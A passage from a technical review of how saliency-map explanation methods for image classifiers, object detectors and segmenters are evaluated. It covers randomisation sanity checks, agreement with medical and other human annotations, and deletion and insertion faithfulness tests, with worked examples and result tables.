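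In the label test, the networks got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right but did no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation's map of a handwritten zero also changed, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, and a person could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector. This can happen even in a network with one small filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. In a uniform area the pattern of activity is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. A convolutional network can therefore produce edge-like maps without having learned anything.

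Guided backpropagation's maps don't depend on a model's later layers, but they do depend on some of its earlier weights. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that the maps didn't change however many layers they randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own tests, the maps still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still gives guided backpropagation as the example of a failed sanity check.

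### Why some methods ignore the later layers

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation on a simple random network approximately redraws the input image. In a network with one layer of filters, a patch y of the image contributes

Σᵢ h(vᵢ) · wᵢ · [wᵢ·y > 0]

to the map. Here wᵢ is a filter, vᵢ is the weight that connects its response to the class score, and the bracket is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. For the plain gradient, h(v) = v. Guided backpropagation discards negative values, so h(v) = max(v, 0).

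In a small example, a patch of two pixels has values (2, 0), and a network applies four filters to it: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with output weight v = 1 and once with v = −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond to the patch. In the plain gradient, their positive and negative copies cancel, which leaves (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive copies and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the original patch.

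With many random filters, the same thing happens approximately at every patch, because the filters that respond to a patch point in its direction on average and their other components cancel. The result doesn't depend on the class being explained, because about half the weights are positive for any class. The plain gradient gives noise because its cancellation is imperfect.

This effect depends on small filters. According to the theory, a close reconstruction needs at most about a thousand filters if each covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reconstructed an image of a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

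Training makes the convolutional layers block some patches, such as those without edges, so guided backpropagation's map becomes a filtered copy of the image. When Nie and colleagues randomised the final layers of VGG-16, a standard classifier, the map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, but guided backpropagation's map stayed almost the same.

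Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the score back through the network in shares. One common variant counts only positive contributions. Suppose each layer has two neurons, A and B. Neuron A passes 70% of its share to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while neuron B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The table shows two explanations, one starting with the whole score on A ("cat") and the other with the whole score on B ("dog").

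| Layers passed | "Cat": share on A and B | "Dog": share on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0% | 0%, 100% |
| 1 | 70%, 30% | 40%, 60% |
| 2 | 61%, 39% | 52%, 48% |
| 5 | 57.2%, 42.8% | 57.0%, 43.0% |

After five layers, the two explanations are practically the same. In general, each layer multiplies the shares by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, C = cγᵀ. For any starting vector v,

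Cv = (γᵀv)c,

so v can change only the size or sign of the result, never its pattern c.

On VGG-16, this LRP variant gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Across 200 ImageNet images, every method with a modified backward rule failed the randomisation test except DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing, DeepLIFT's maps converged too. Masking methods and methods that use the true gradient don't have this problem.

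Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the fault because standard test pictures contain only one class of object. Street scenes contain several, so an LRP map for a detector might not distinguish the evidence for "rider" from that for "person", though it would probably still fall near the right box because the shares start there and spread gradually. This prediction is an inference from classifiers.

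These maps can still be useful even if they fail the test. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that they show the input information a network uses rather than a score for each input, and notes that they have helped people detect spurious correlations.

### Is the test fair?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the original test doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A map that highlights the digit is right for the trained network and may also be right for a random one, so similar maps needn't mean that the method is at fault.

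They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the added shape. In another, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only one determining the label. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and gave different maps for a random network.

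Yona and Greenfeld show only example maps, without similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation can reflect training. They don't refute Nie and colleagues, because a network trained to ignore circles may learn to filter them out in its early layers, which do affect guided backpropagation. The test compared fully trained networks with fully random ones, so it couldn't show whether the last layers mattered. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes more broadly that a failure is specific to a combination of method, network and task.

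Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Several of them helped to invent LRP, which does badly on it, but their arguments can be checked independently. The simplest concerns noise. Leaving out small constants, one factor of SSIM is

2σ_AB / (σ_A² + σ_B²),

where σ_AB is the covariance of two maps and σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is also about zero, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the model and drew fresh noise each time would beat almost every real method. This favours the plain gradient, whose maps are noisy anyway.

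Their other objections concern randomising from the output backwards:

- If the early layers don't respond to a pixel, the later layers can't use it, whether they are trained or random. A faithful map should leave that pixel blank in both cases.
- Many networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its 1,000 class scores remained strongly correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should then stay similar too.
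- Strong signals from the early layers usually still dominate after random weighting. Take two equally large groups of neurons, one with activations at least ten times those of the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the highest-ranked regions of an image and records the drop in the class score. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. This doesn't show that guided backpropagation's maps depend on the class being explained, because in a photograph with one main object, a map that outlines the object will score well for whatever class the network predicts.

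### Proposed repairs

The easiest fix is to keep the plus and minus signs when comparing maps. Binder and colleagues cite a note by two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients showing that the method then passes the randomisation test. Keeping the signs helps only if the user also sees them, and many heatmaps don't show them.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check. A noisy method would still pass, but it would no longer score higher than other methods that pass. They also suggest measuring change only at pixels the early layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. Both changes would stop the test from penalising maps for staying the same where the model has stayed the same. They admit that such versions are hard to define formally or have to be adapted to each architecture. Randomising from the image towards the output might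 also help, because it removes the strong early signals.

Sixt and colleagues randomise the backward signal instead of the weights. They pass two unrelated random vectors back from a chosen layer towards the image and measure the angle between the results. If the results point in the same direction, the layers above the chosen one cannot affect the pattern of the map. Because the model never changes, this test avoids the objection about leftover signals in a half-random model.

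Some researchers have tried to fix LRP by using a different rule for the last layers of the network, and on VGG-16 the maps then change under randomisation. But Sixt and colleagues used the same measure to show that the later layers mostly made existing regions brighter or darker and couldn't bring out different details.

### The test on three detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both tests to detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors trained on COCO: Faster R-CNN and two one-stage detectors, the older SSD512 and the newer EfficientDet-D0. They explained class scores and box coordinates for 15 COCO images while randomising the weights from the last layers backwards.

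They judged the maps by eye on six criteria. A combination of detector and method gained a point if the random model's map:

- didn't look like the output of an edge detector;
- didn't highlight only the object being explained;
- highlighted more than one object;
- had a different texture from the trained model's map;
- had no artefacts such as checkerboard patterns;
- had a different range of raw values.

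It lost a point for each criterion it failed, and got one extra point if it met any of them. The highest possible score was therefore 7, and a score of 1 means it met three criteria and failed three.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | The same with SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | The same with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
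| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method. The scores are consistent with that, but guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet has none. Its two scores of 7 are therefore scores for the plain gradient, which also passed on classifiers. On Faster R-CNN, where guided backpropagation does differ from the plain gradient, it scored four points lower than Integrated Gradients.

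The criteria also make a high score less informative than it seems. Four of them concern only how the random model's map looks. The change in raw values is a weak sign because two maps can earn that point even if they look identical after the usual rescaling. EfficientDet's maps turned into pure noise, which a gradient method should produce for a random network, but Binder and colleagues showed that a useless method can produce it too.

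The study's verdicts also conflict. In the text, Padmanabhan and colleagues pass all twelve combinations because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM changed. But they set no limit for how far SSIM must fall, so they also pass combinations to which they gave low visual scores. Elsewhere they describe Faster R-CNN as failing and SSD's maps as insensitive to random weights. For guided backpropagation on Faster R-CNN, the SSIM was high because a similar checkerboard pattern appeared in the maps before and after randomisation. That high SSIM is consistent with the low visual score, and passing all twelve combinations is hard to justify.

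The label test used sonar images of marine debris, such as chains and drink cartons, instead of COCO, because training a detector on COCO takes too long. It compared an SSD trained on the correct labels with one trained on random labels and noisy boxes until it reached an mAP of 80% on its training images. No explanation method failed the test. The second detector's maps were generally smoother, but for some objects only the texture and the strength of the values differed. Because the labels and boxes were changed together, it is impossible to tell which change affected the maps.

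Fifteen images and a visual score are weak evidence for ranking detectors, but stronger evidence that a result from one detector may not hold for another. A team should therefore run the test on the detector it uses.

None of these studies tested a segmentation model. In theory, guided backpropagation on a convolutional segmenter should still redraw much of the image, because the effect comes from small filters and discarded negative values, which don't depend on the type of output. U-Net has long skip connections that carry fine detail past its bottleneck. Randomising only the bottleneck would leave those connections intact, so a similar map afterwards wouldn't prove that the explanation method is at fault.

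### What a pass means

Masking methods such as D-RISE should pass these tests almost automatically, because they build their maps from the detector's outputs, and a detector with random weights gives very different outputs. Passing therefore can't show whether the masks were too coarse or whether grey patches misled the detector.

An explanation must be sensitive to the model to be faithful, but sensitivity isn't enough. A method can pass both tests without showing which pixels the network used. For example, a program could use a network's weights as the starting number for a random-number generator and display the resulting noise as a heatmap. The map would be the same every time for the same network and completely different if the weights changed, whether through randomisation or through training on shuffled labels.

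## Comparison with human annotations

Many researchers judge a saliency map by whether it marks the region that a person outlined as the object or the disease. This is especially common in medicine, where public collections of scans often include experts' outlines. Most of these studies test image classifiers. They include detectors and segmenters mainly as alternatives to compare with the maps.

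### Measures of agreement

In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside the annotated region, and a method's score is its share of hits. The energy-based version counts all the heat in the map:

E = (sum of Sᵢ over the pixels in G) / (sum of Sᵢ over all pixels),

where Sᵢ is the map's value at pixel i and G is the annotated region.

For overlap measures, researchers choose a threshold and keep the set S of pixels above it. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, use IoU and two related measures:

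- saliency cover = |S ∩ G| / |S|, which falls when the map marks irrelevant areas
- ground-truth cover = |S ∩ G| / |G|, which falls when the map misses part of the annotation.

The measures can give very different scores to the same map. For example, a tumour might fill 10 of the 100 cells in a scan, and the map might have a value of 10 in one tumour cell, 1 in each of 30 healthy cells and 0 elsewhere. This map scores a hit in the pointing game, but its energy score, the share of its heat inside the tumour, is only 25%. Its IoU is 0.025 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.1 with a threshold of 5. The energy score also depends on the size of the object. A map that is equally bright everywhere has an energy score equal to the share of the image the object fills, so it scores high for a bus close to the camera and low for a small nodule.

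Zeng and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise drowning in CT scans taken after death. Four radiological technologists annotated signs such as fluid in the airways on 150 images from 25 drowning cases. The explanation maps were made with Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that masks the image with each feature map and weights that map by the resulting class score. In the table, AUC measures how well a classifier separates drowning from non-drowning cases (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the other figures are medians.

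| Classifier | AUC | IoU, whole map | Saliency cover, whole map | Ground-truth cover, whole map | IoU, hottest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Inception-ResNet | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The model that agrees best with the annotations is AlexNet when the whole map is compared and VGG16 when only the hottest part is. Agreement also depends on the annotator. AlexNet's whole maps had a median IoU of 0.42 with one technologist's annotations and 0.52 with another's.

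The most accurate classifier had the lowest agreement with the annotations on both versions of the map, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that the more accurate models overfitted the small dataset. But Inception-ResNet's whole maps covered all the annotated areas and a large area outside them. Maps that coarse can't show which parts of the image the network used, so they are poor evidence that it used the wrong ones.

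### Chest X-rays and the average outline

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. They trained classifiers to recognise pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or pneumonia, using yes-or-no labels that did not include the disease's location. In the test sets, experts had outlined the pneumothorax in 246 images and drawn boxes around the pneumonia in 601.

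They measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which treats each pixel's value as a prediction that the pixel is diseased and covers every possible threshold. They compared the maps with the output of a segmenter (U-Net) or a detector (RetinaNet) trained on the annotations, and with the average of all the annotations in the training and validation sets, which was the same for every patient.

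| Source of the map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average annotation | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| U-Net or RetinaNet | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole image regions, did significantly better than the average annotation, a baseline that marks the same usual place on every X-ray. On pneumothorax, four methods did significantly worse than this baseline.

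XRAI agreed best with the doctors but was among the methods least sensitive to what the classifier had learned. It was one of those that failed the weight randomisation test on both datasets, perhaps because the regions it scores come from the image and do not depend on the weights. The two methods that use SmoothGrad located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained.

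Arun and colleagues also measured repeatability, by comparing the maps of two separately trained copies of the same network, and reproducibility, by comparing the maps of two different networks. On pneumothorax, the SSIM between the two copies' maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two U-Nets reached 0.976. On pneumonia, XRAI scored 0.836, above the 0.802 of two RetinaNets, but SmoothGrad scored only 0.270. Most methods scored even lower across different networks. These comparisons put the maps at a disadvantage, because faithful maps of two classifiers can differ, as with the two sink detectors described earlier, whereas the U-Nets learned to reproduce the same outlines.

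No saliency method met all four criteria. Arun and colleagues recommend training a detector or a segmenter to locate disease, and their results support this. But the U-Net's advantage is weak evidence of how well the maps explain the classifiers, because the U-Net was trained on outlines that the classifiers were not trained on. The U-Net also doesn't explain the outlines it produces.

### Radiologists and 3D scans

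*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui et al., 2022) compared seven saliency methods with a human benchmark. One group of radiologists drew the reference outlines and another group outlined the same findings, so the human score allows for ordinary disagreement between experts. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, where a coarse heatmap should be least accurate. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the classifier was more confident.

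More recent work on 3D scans found even lower agreement for Grad-CAM. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist rated 150 maps from each of two classifiers without knowing which one produced each map. The classifiers were a 3D ResNet, explained with Grad-CAM, and a transformer that processes a scan slice by slice, explained with its attention weights. The radiologist judged whether each map highlighted a slice containing the lesion and whether it pointed to the lesion's core.

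| Scans | ResNet: right slice | ResNet: core | Transformer: right slice | Transformer: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Lung CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| All | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The difference is large, but the study changed both the classifier and the explanation method, so it can't show which was responsible. On knee images, the ResNet had an AUC of only 0.69 and may not have learned to find the tears. On breast images, its AUC was 0.91, so it had learned useful features that its maps didn't locate. Müller-Franzes and colleagues acknowledge that one radiologist's yes-or-no ratings are subjective and that measuring overlap would have been more objective.

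### Reasons for low agreement

A map that misses the outlined disease gets the same low score whether the explanation is wrong or the classifier uses something else. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat pneumothorax. Much of the tube lies outside the outlined area, so if a classifier relied on it, a faithful map would score badly.

Something similar may have happened with the brain scans in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026). A classifier recognised pituitary tumours with 95% accuracy, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases, and only 3% of the heat was there. Earlier research on the same scans had shown that a model can predict the type of tumour without using the tumour itself, partly because of how people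 had selected the slices. Grad-CAM may therefore have correctly highlighted other areas that the classifier used, or it may have missed the tumour when the classifier did use it.

Agreement can also depend on where the images come from. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (2023), most saliency maps for eyes with glaucoma highlighted the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, as medical criteria would suggest, but only on the researchers' own dataset. On images from other sources, the classifiers were less accurate and the agreement disappeared. The study suggests that the drop in accuracy and the loss of agreement are related, but adds that gradient methods can also fail on their own when a network's output has levelled off.

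The baseline used in Integrated Gradients can shift attributions away from the disease. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that some diseases show up as an absence. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for example, a missing pressure wave is a sign of disease and appears as low values. With a baseline of zeros, these values get almost no attribution, just as black pixels get none with a black baseline.

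Geiger and colleagues use a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same image, which serves as the baseline. If the two images differ only in the diseased pixels, all the attribution falls on the disease. They report more faithful and more clinically relevant maps on three medical datasets. But the formula gives unchanged pixels zero attribution for any classifier, even one with random weights. If the generative model removed a pneumothorax but left the chest tube in place, the tube would get no attribution however much the classifier relied on it. Their definition of a perfect baseline excludes such an image, because the classifier's score would not become neutral, but a generated image may not meet that definition.

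### The painted box

Agreement with human annotations is even weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful when the model is a detector or segmenter, because the model's output is already a location. A program could make a saliency map by filling in each box that a detector predicts and brightening the centre slightly. If the boxes were accurate, the map could agree well with the annotations, even though the program used no information about how the detector found the objects.

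A map that is brightest at the centre of the predicted box scores a hit in the pointing game for every correct detection. A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU with the annotator's box is at least 0.5, which means the overlap must cover at least half of the predicted box. Because the overlap is a rectangle, it must span at least half the predicted box's width and half its height, so it contains the centre.

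The other measures give a perfect score if the predicted box is perfect, and still give a high score if it isn't. In the earlier example of a box 20 pixels too far to the right, the map has the same IoU as the box, 0.67, and about 80% of its heat falls inside the annotator's box. The painted box would also pass the weight randomisation test, because a detector with random weights predicts different boxes.

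A faithful map can score much worse than one that just paints the annotated box. Suppose a detector recognizes a sink mainly by the tap, which lies outside the box, and a faithful map places 60% of its heat there, including its highest point. This map misses in the pointing game and has an energy score of 40%. The painted box gets a hit and 100%, even though it doesn't show that the detector relies on the tap.

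Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* (2022) explains that heatmaps could help doctors notice when a model is focusing on irrelevant parts of an image. Researchers who choose a method because its maps agree with human annotations will tend to choose one that rarely reveals this problem, which defeats a common purpose of saliency maps.

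The same trick works for segmentation. If the program displays the predicted mask as the explanation, the explanation's overlap with the annotation equals the segmenter's own accuracy. For the best polyp segmenter in the 2022 ranking described earlier, such an explanation would get a Dice score of 0.941. Heatmaps from a segmenter's last layers can come close to reproducing the predicted mask by accident.

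Pointing-game scores for detector methods such as D-RISE therefore mean little without the painted box's score for comparison. Arun and colleagues' results would likewise have looked better without the average annotation. It is more informative to test whether a map contains anything that the box or mask doesn't. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2026) produces a separate map for each lesion that a segmenter outlines, and cites earlier work in which features of saliency maps helped improve lesion detection. A painted mask could supply only a lesion's size, shape and position, so an improvement beyond what those allow would be evidence that the maps contain more than that.

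### Training a model to have better maps

Some researchers add a term to a model's training that rewards better saliency maps, so the model learns to produce certain maps as well as correct answers. Researchers often judge the result by how much saliency falls inside annotated regions. Akter and colleagues tested whether improving this measure also makes the maps more faithful, using 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour.

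They trained one classifier in the ordinary way and another with a consistency penalty, so that its total loss was

L = L_classification + 0.25 · L_consistency.

The penalty is low if flipping or cropping an image changes its Grad-CAM map in the same way and the map differs from those of other images in the batch. Training did not use the tumour outlines, so it was not guaranteed to improve agreement with them.

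| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Energy inside the tumour (higher is better) | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of localisation improved. Of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The changes in insertion and deletion were smaller than the variation between the five groups of patients in the cross-validation. The experiment supports the paper's claim that better localisation is not enough to show better faithfulness. It doesn't prove that consistency training never improves faithfulness, because it used only one dataset, one type of network and one random seed.

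When training uses the annotations directly, as it did for the prototype detector PIEDet, agreement with the annotations shows only that the training worked.

### Saliency maps as segmentation labels

Outlining objects by hand is slow, so some teams train segmenters from image labels alone, which is called weakly supervised segmentation. They train a classifier to recognise, say, birds, then train the segmenter on the classifier's saliency maps, treating these explanations as rough annotations of the birds' outlines.

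Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, argue that explanation maps and human annotations have different purposes. If a classifier recognises a bird by its belly, a map that marks only the belly explains the classification well but outlines the bird badly, and a segmenter trained on that map may leave out the wings. A segmenter may also learn to label water as "boat" if its training maps come from a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them.

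One paper compared nine saliency methods on a single ResNet-50 classifier. On Pascal VOC, the IoU between the maps and the true outlines ranged from 0.40 for KernelSHAP and the gradient method VarGrad to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. The maps also differed between methods, and the overlap between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. Grad-CAM's IoU of 0.70 is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding elsewhere that it covers only 50 to 60% of the object on average, because IoU can't exceed coverage if both use the same outlines and threshold. The coverage figure used outlines from SAM 2, the second of Meta's Segment Anything models, which may explain some of the difference.

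Somani and Prasad then combined several maps and used the result to prompt SAM 2, with bright pixels as points on the object and dim pixels as points on the background. The resulting masks reached an mIoU of 78.4 on Pascal VOC, compared with 79.4 for a DeepLab model trained on full outlines. Somani and Prasad attribute this result to SAM 2's ability to correct and extend the maps, although combining the maps also gained at least five points over the best single map.

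They suggest that the quality of the final masks could help measure the quality of explanations. This would bring back the problem of the painted box. SAM 2 can often outline a whole bird from one point on its wing, so a map that highlights the wing could lead to an excellent mask even if the classifier never used the wing.

### When agreement is evidence

Comparing a map with an outline directly measures plausibility. It also tests whether people could use the map to find a tumour, provided the map beats simple alternatives such as the average annotation. A map that consistently marks something outside the object is a good reason to test the model, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the watermark on horse images.

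Agreement with human annotations is evidence of a map's faithfulness only when independent evidence shows which region the model uses. Suppose replacing the background with several others doesn't change a classifier's score for "cow", but replacing the cow makes the score collapse. A map with most of its heat on the background is then probably wrong. If most of the heat is on the cow, the map has passed a test of faithfulness, although the test can't show whether the classifier used the horns or the legs.

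## Tests that delete or restore image regions

If a saliency map marks the pixels a model relies on, hiding those pixels should change the output more than hiding others would. Researchers often use automatic scores based on this idea to compare the faithfulness of different explanation methods. The scores need no human annotations, so a map can score well for marking a tap outside a sink's bounding box if the model relies on the tap to detect the sink. However, the scores depend on how the model responds to images with hidden pixels, which may differ from how it processes intact ones.

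### Deletion and insertion step by step

A deletion test removes pixels in batches, starting with those the map ranks highest, and runs the model again after each batch until the image is blank. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the target score against the share of the image removed. A low deletion score is good because it means the target score fell early.

Suppose a program removes an image one quarter at a time, and two explanation maps rank the quarters in opposite orders. The table shows the model's confidence after each removal.

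| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

Each step adds to the total the average of the confidences before and after it, multiplied by the step's width. The first step of map A adds (0.90 + 0.30)/2 × 0.25 = 0.15. Map A has the smaller total, so its ranking is better.

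The insertion score reverses the process, starting with a blank image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Map A's score can be worked out from the table. Its top-ranked quarter is removed last under map B, and the model's confidence with only that quarter visible is 0.40. Map A's insertion curve is therefore map B's deletion curve in reverse (0, 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90), with an area of 0.60. Some studies report the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is 0.375 for map A and −0.375 for map B.

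Insertion and deletion scores can disagree because insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the output, while deletion tests whether the model can produce it without them. In the earlier bicycle example, the model's score was 0.9 with at least one wheel visible and 0.1 with neither. Suppose the image has four equal parts: two wheels, the road and the sky. One map ranks both wheels first, and another ranks one wheel first and the other last. Both maps have an insertion score of 0.80, because inserting the first wheel is enough to raise the model's score to 0.9. The first map has a deletion score of 0.40, but the second has 0.80 because it leaves a wheel in place until the final step.

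Both scores depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map with nearly all its heat on one headlight and a map with heat spread over the whole car get the same scores if their rankings match, although a person would read the two maps very differently.

For detectors, the result of these tests also depends on which score is measured. If the left half of a car is hidden, the detector may still report "car" with a confidence of 0.85 instead of 0.90 but draw a box half as wide. The class score barely changes, while D-RISE's similarity score drops by about half because the new box's overlap with the old one is only 0.5.

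The deletion score also depends on object size. A distant pedestrian of 20 by 50 pixels fills about 0.3% of a 640 by 480 image. If hiding the pedestrian ends the detection, any map that ranks those pixels among its top 3% gets a deletion score below 0.03, whatever else it marks. The painted box described in the previous section would also do well, since it removes the object first. It should score worse than an explanation method's map only where the detector relies on one part of the object. D-RISE's maps suggest that this happens, for example with cats that a detector recognises mainly by the face. A painted box would remove the middle of the cat before the face.

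### Results on detectors

Petsiuk and colleagues computed both scores for every detection that YOLOv3 made on COCO's 2017 validation images. They tracked the similarity score instead of the class probability.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 0.0440 | 0.5622 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0464 | 0.4561 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0762 | 0.4050 |

D-RISE is clearly ahead on insertion but leads the plain gradient by only 0.0024 on deletion. All three deletion scores are very low. For an area of 0.044, a curve falling in a straight line from 1 would have to reach zero after about 9% of the pixels were deleted. One reason may be that the similarity score falls to near zero when any of its three factors does. The plain gradient may also do well on deletion because its map is speckled, and scattered changes can mislead a network. The comparison didn't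 include deleting pixels in random order, which would show how much of the drop comes from damage alone.

The comparison was also uneven. D-RISE explained the box, class and objectness together, while the two gradient methods explained only the class probability. The test measured all three, so part of D-RISE's lead may come from explaining the same outputs that the test measured. ODAM, a gradient method that can explain one box at a time, would have been a stronger baseline.

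*ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) compared three methods made for detectors: D-RISE, D-CLOSE and G-CAME. Like D-RISE, D-CLOSE hides random parts of the image, but it cuts the image into patches of several sizes, corrects for how often each area was visible and merges the resulting maps. G-CAME, a relative of Grad-CAM, multiplies its map by a bell-shaped mask around the object. The table shows each method's insertion score minus its deletion score.

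| Detector and images | D-CLOSE | D-RISE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0.863 | 0.715 | 0.549 |
| YOLOX, COCO | 0.881 | 0.769 | 0.644 |
| Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 0.655 | 0.577 | 0.250 |
| YOLOX, Pascal VOC | 0.676 | 0.672 | 0.329 |

D-CLOSE leads in all four rows, although the count in the paper's text is only three, perhaps because D-CLOSE's lead in the last row is just 0.004. D-RISE has the better deletion score in that row (0.103 against 0.128 for D-CLOSE).

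The pointing game ranks the methods differently. On Faster R-CNN and COCO, the highest point of G-CAME's heatmap fell inside the annotated object in 96.13% of cases, compared with 88.49% for D-CLOSE and 84.12% for D-RISE. G-CAME's bell-shaped mask probably accounts for much of this, because it suppresses heat far from the object whether or not the detector used those regions. A developer who chose a method by the pointing game would pick the one that did worst on the test that removed pixels. G-CAME is faster, however, taking about half a second per explanation, compared with 71 seconds for D-CLOSE and 99 for D-RISE.

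Nguyen and colleagues suggest that G-CAME may miss the exact features behind a detection because it relies on combined activations inside the network, whereas the other two methods measure what happens when parts of the image are removed. That is plausible, but the test also removes parts of the image, which may favor those two methods. Nguyen and colleagues call the experiment a toy example and give no measure of spread, so the last row is best read as a tie. The gap between G-CAME and the other two is too large and consistent to dismiss for those reasons.

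Scores from different studies can't be compared directly. On COCO, D-RISE has an insertion score of 0.56 in the study by Petsiuk and colleagues and 0.81 or 0.87 in *ODExAI*. *ODExAI* used newer or different detectors, 2,000 masks instead of 5,000, and the class probability as the target score.

### A benchmark for segmenters

Sakib and colleagues adapted deletion to segmentation. They tested three convolutional networks (DeepLabV3, FCN and the lightweight LRASPP) on Pascal VOC and on SBD, another set of photographs with outlined objects. For each image, they took the most common object class and used its annotated outline as the target region M. The target score s is the average probability of that class inside M.

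Their main measure is the target deletion drop,

TDD = (s − s′) / s,

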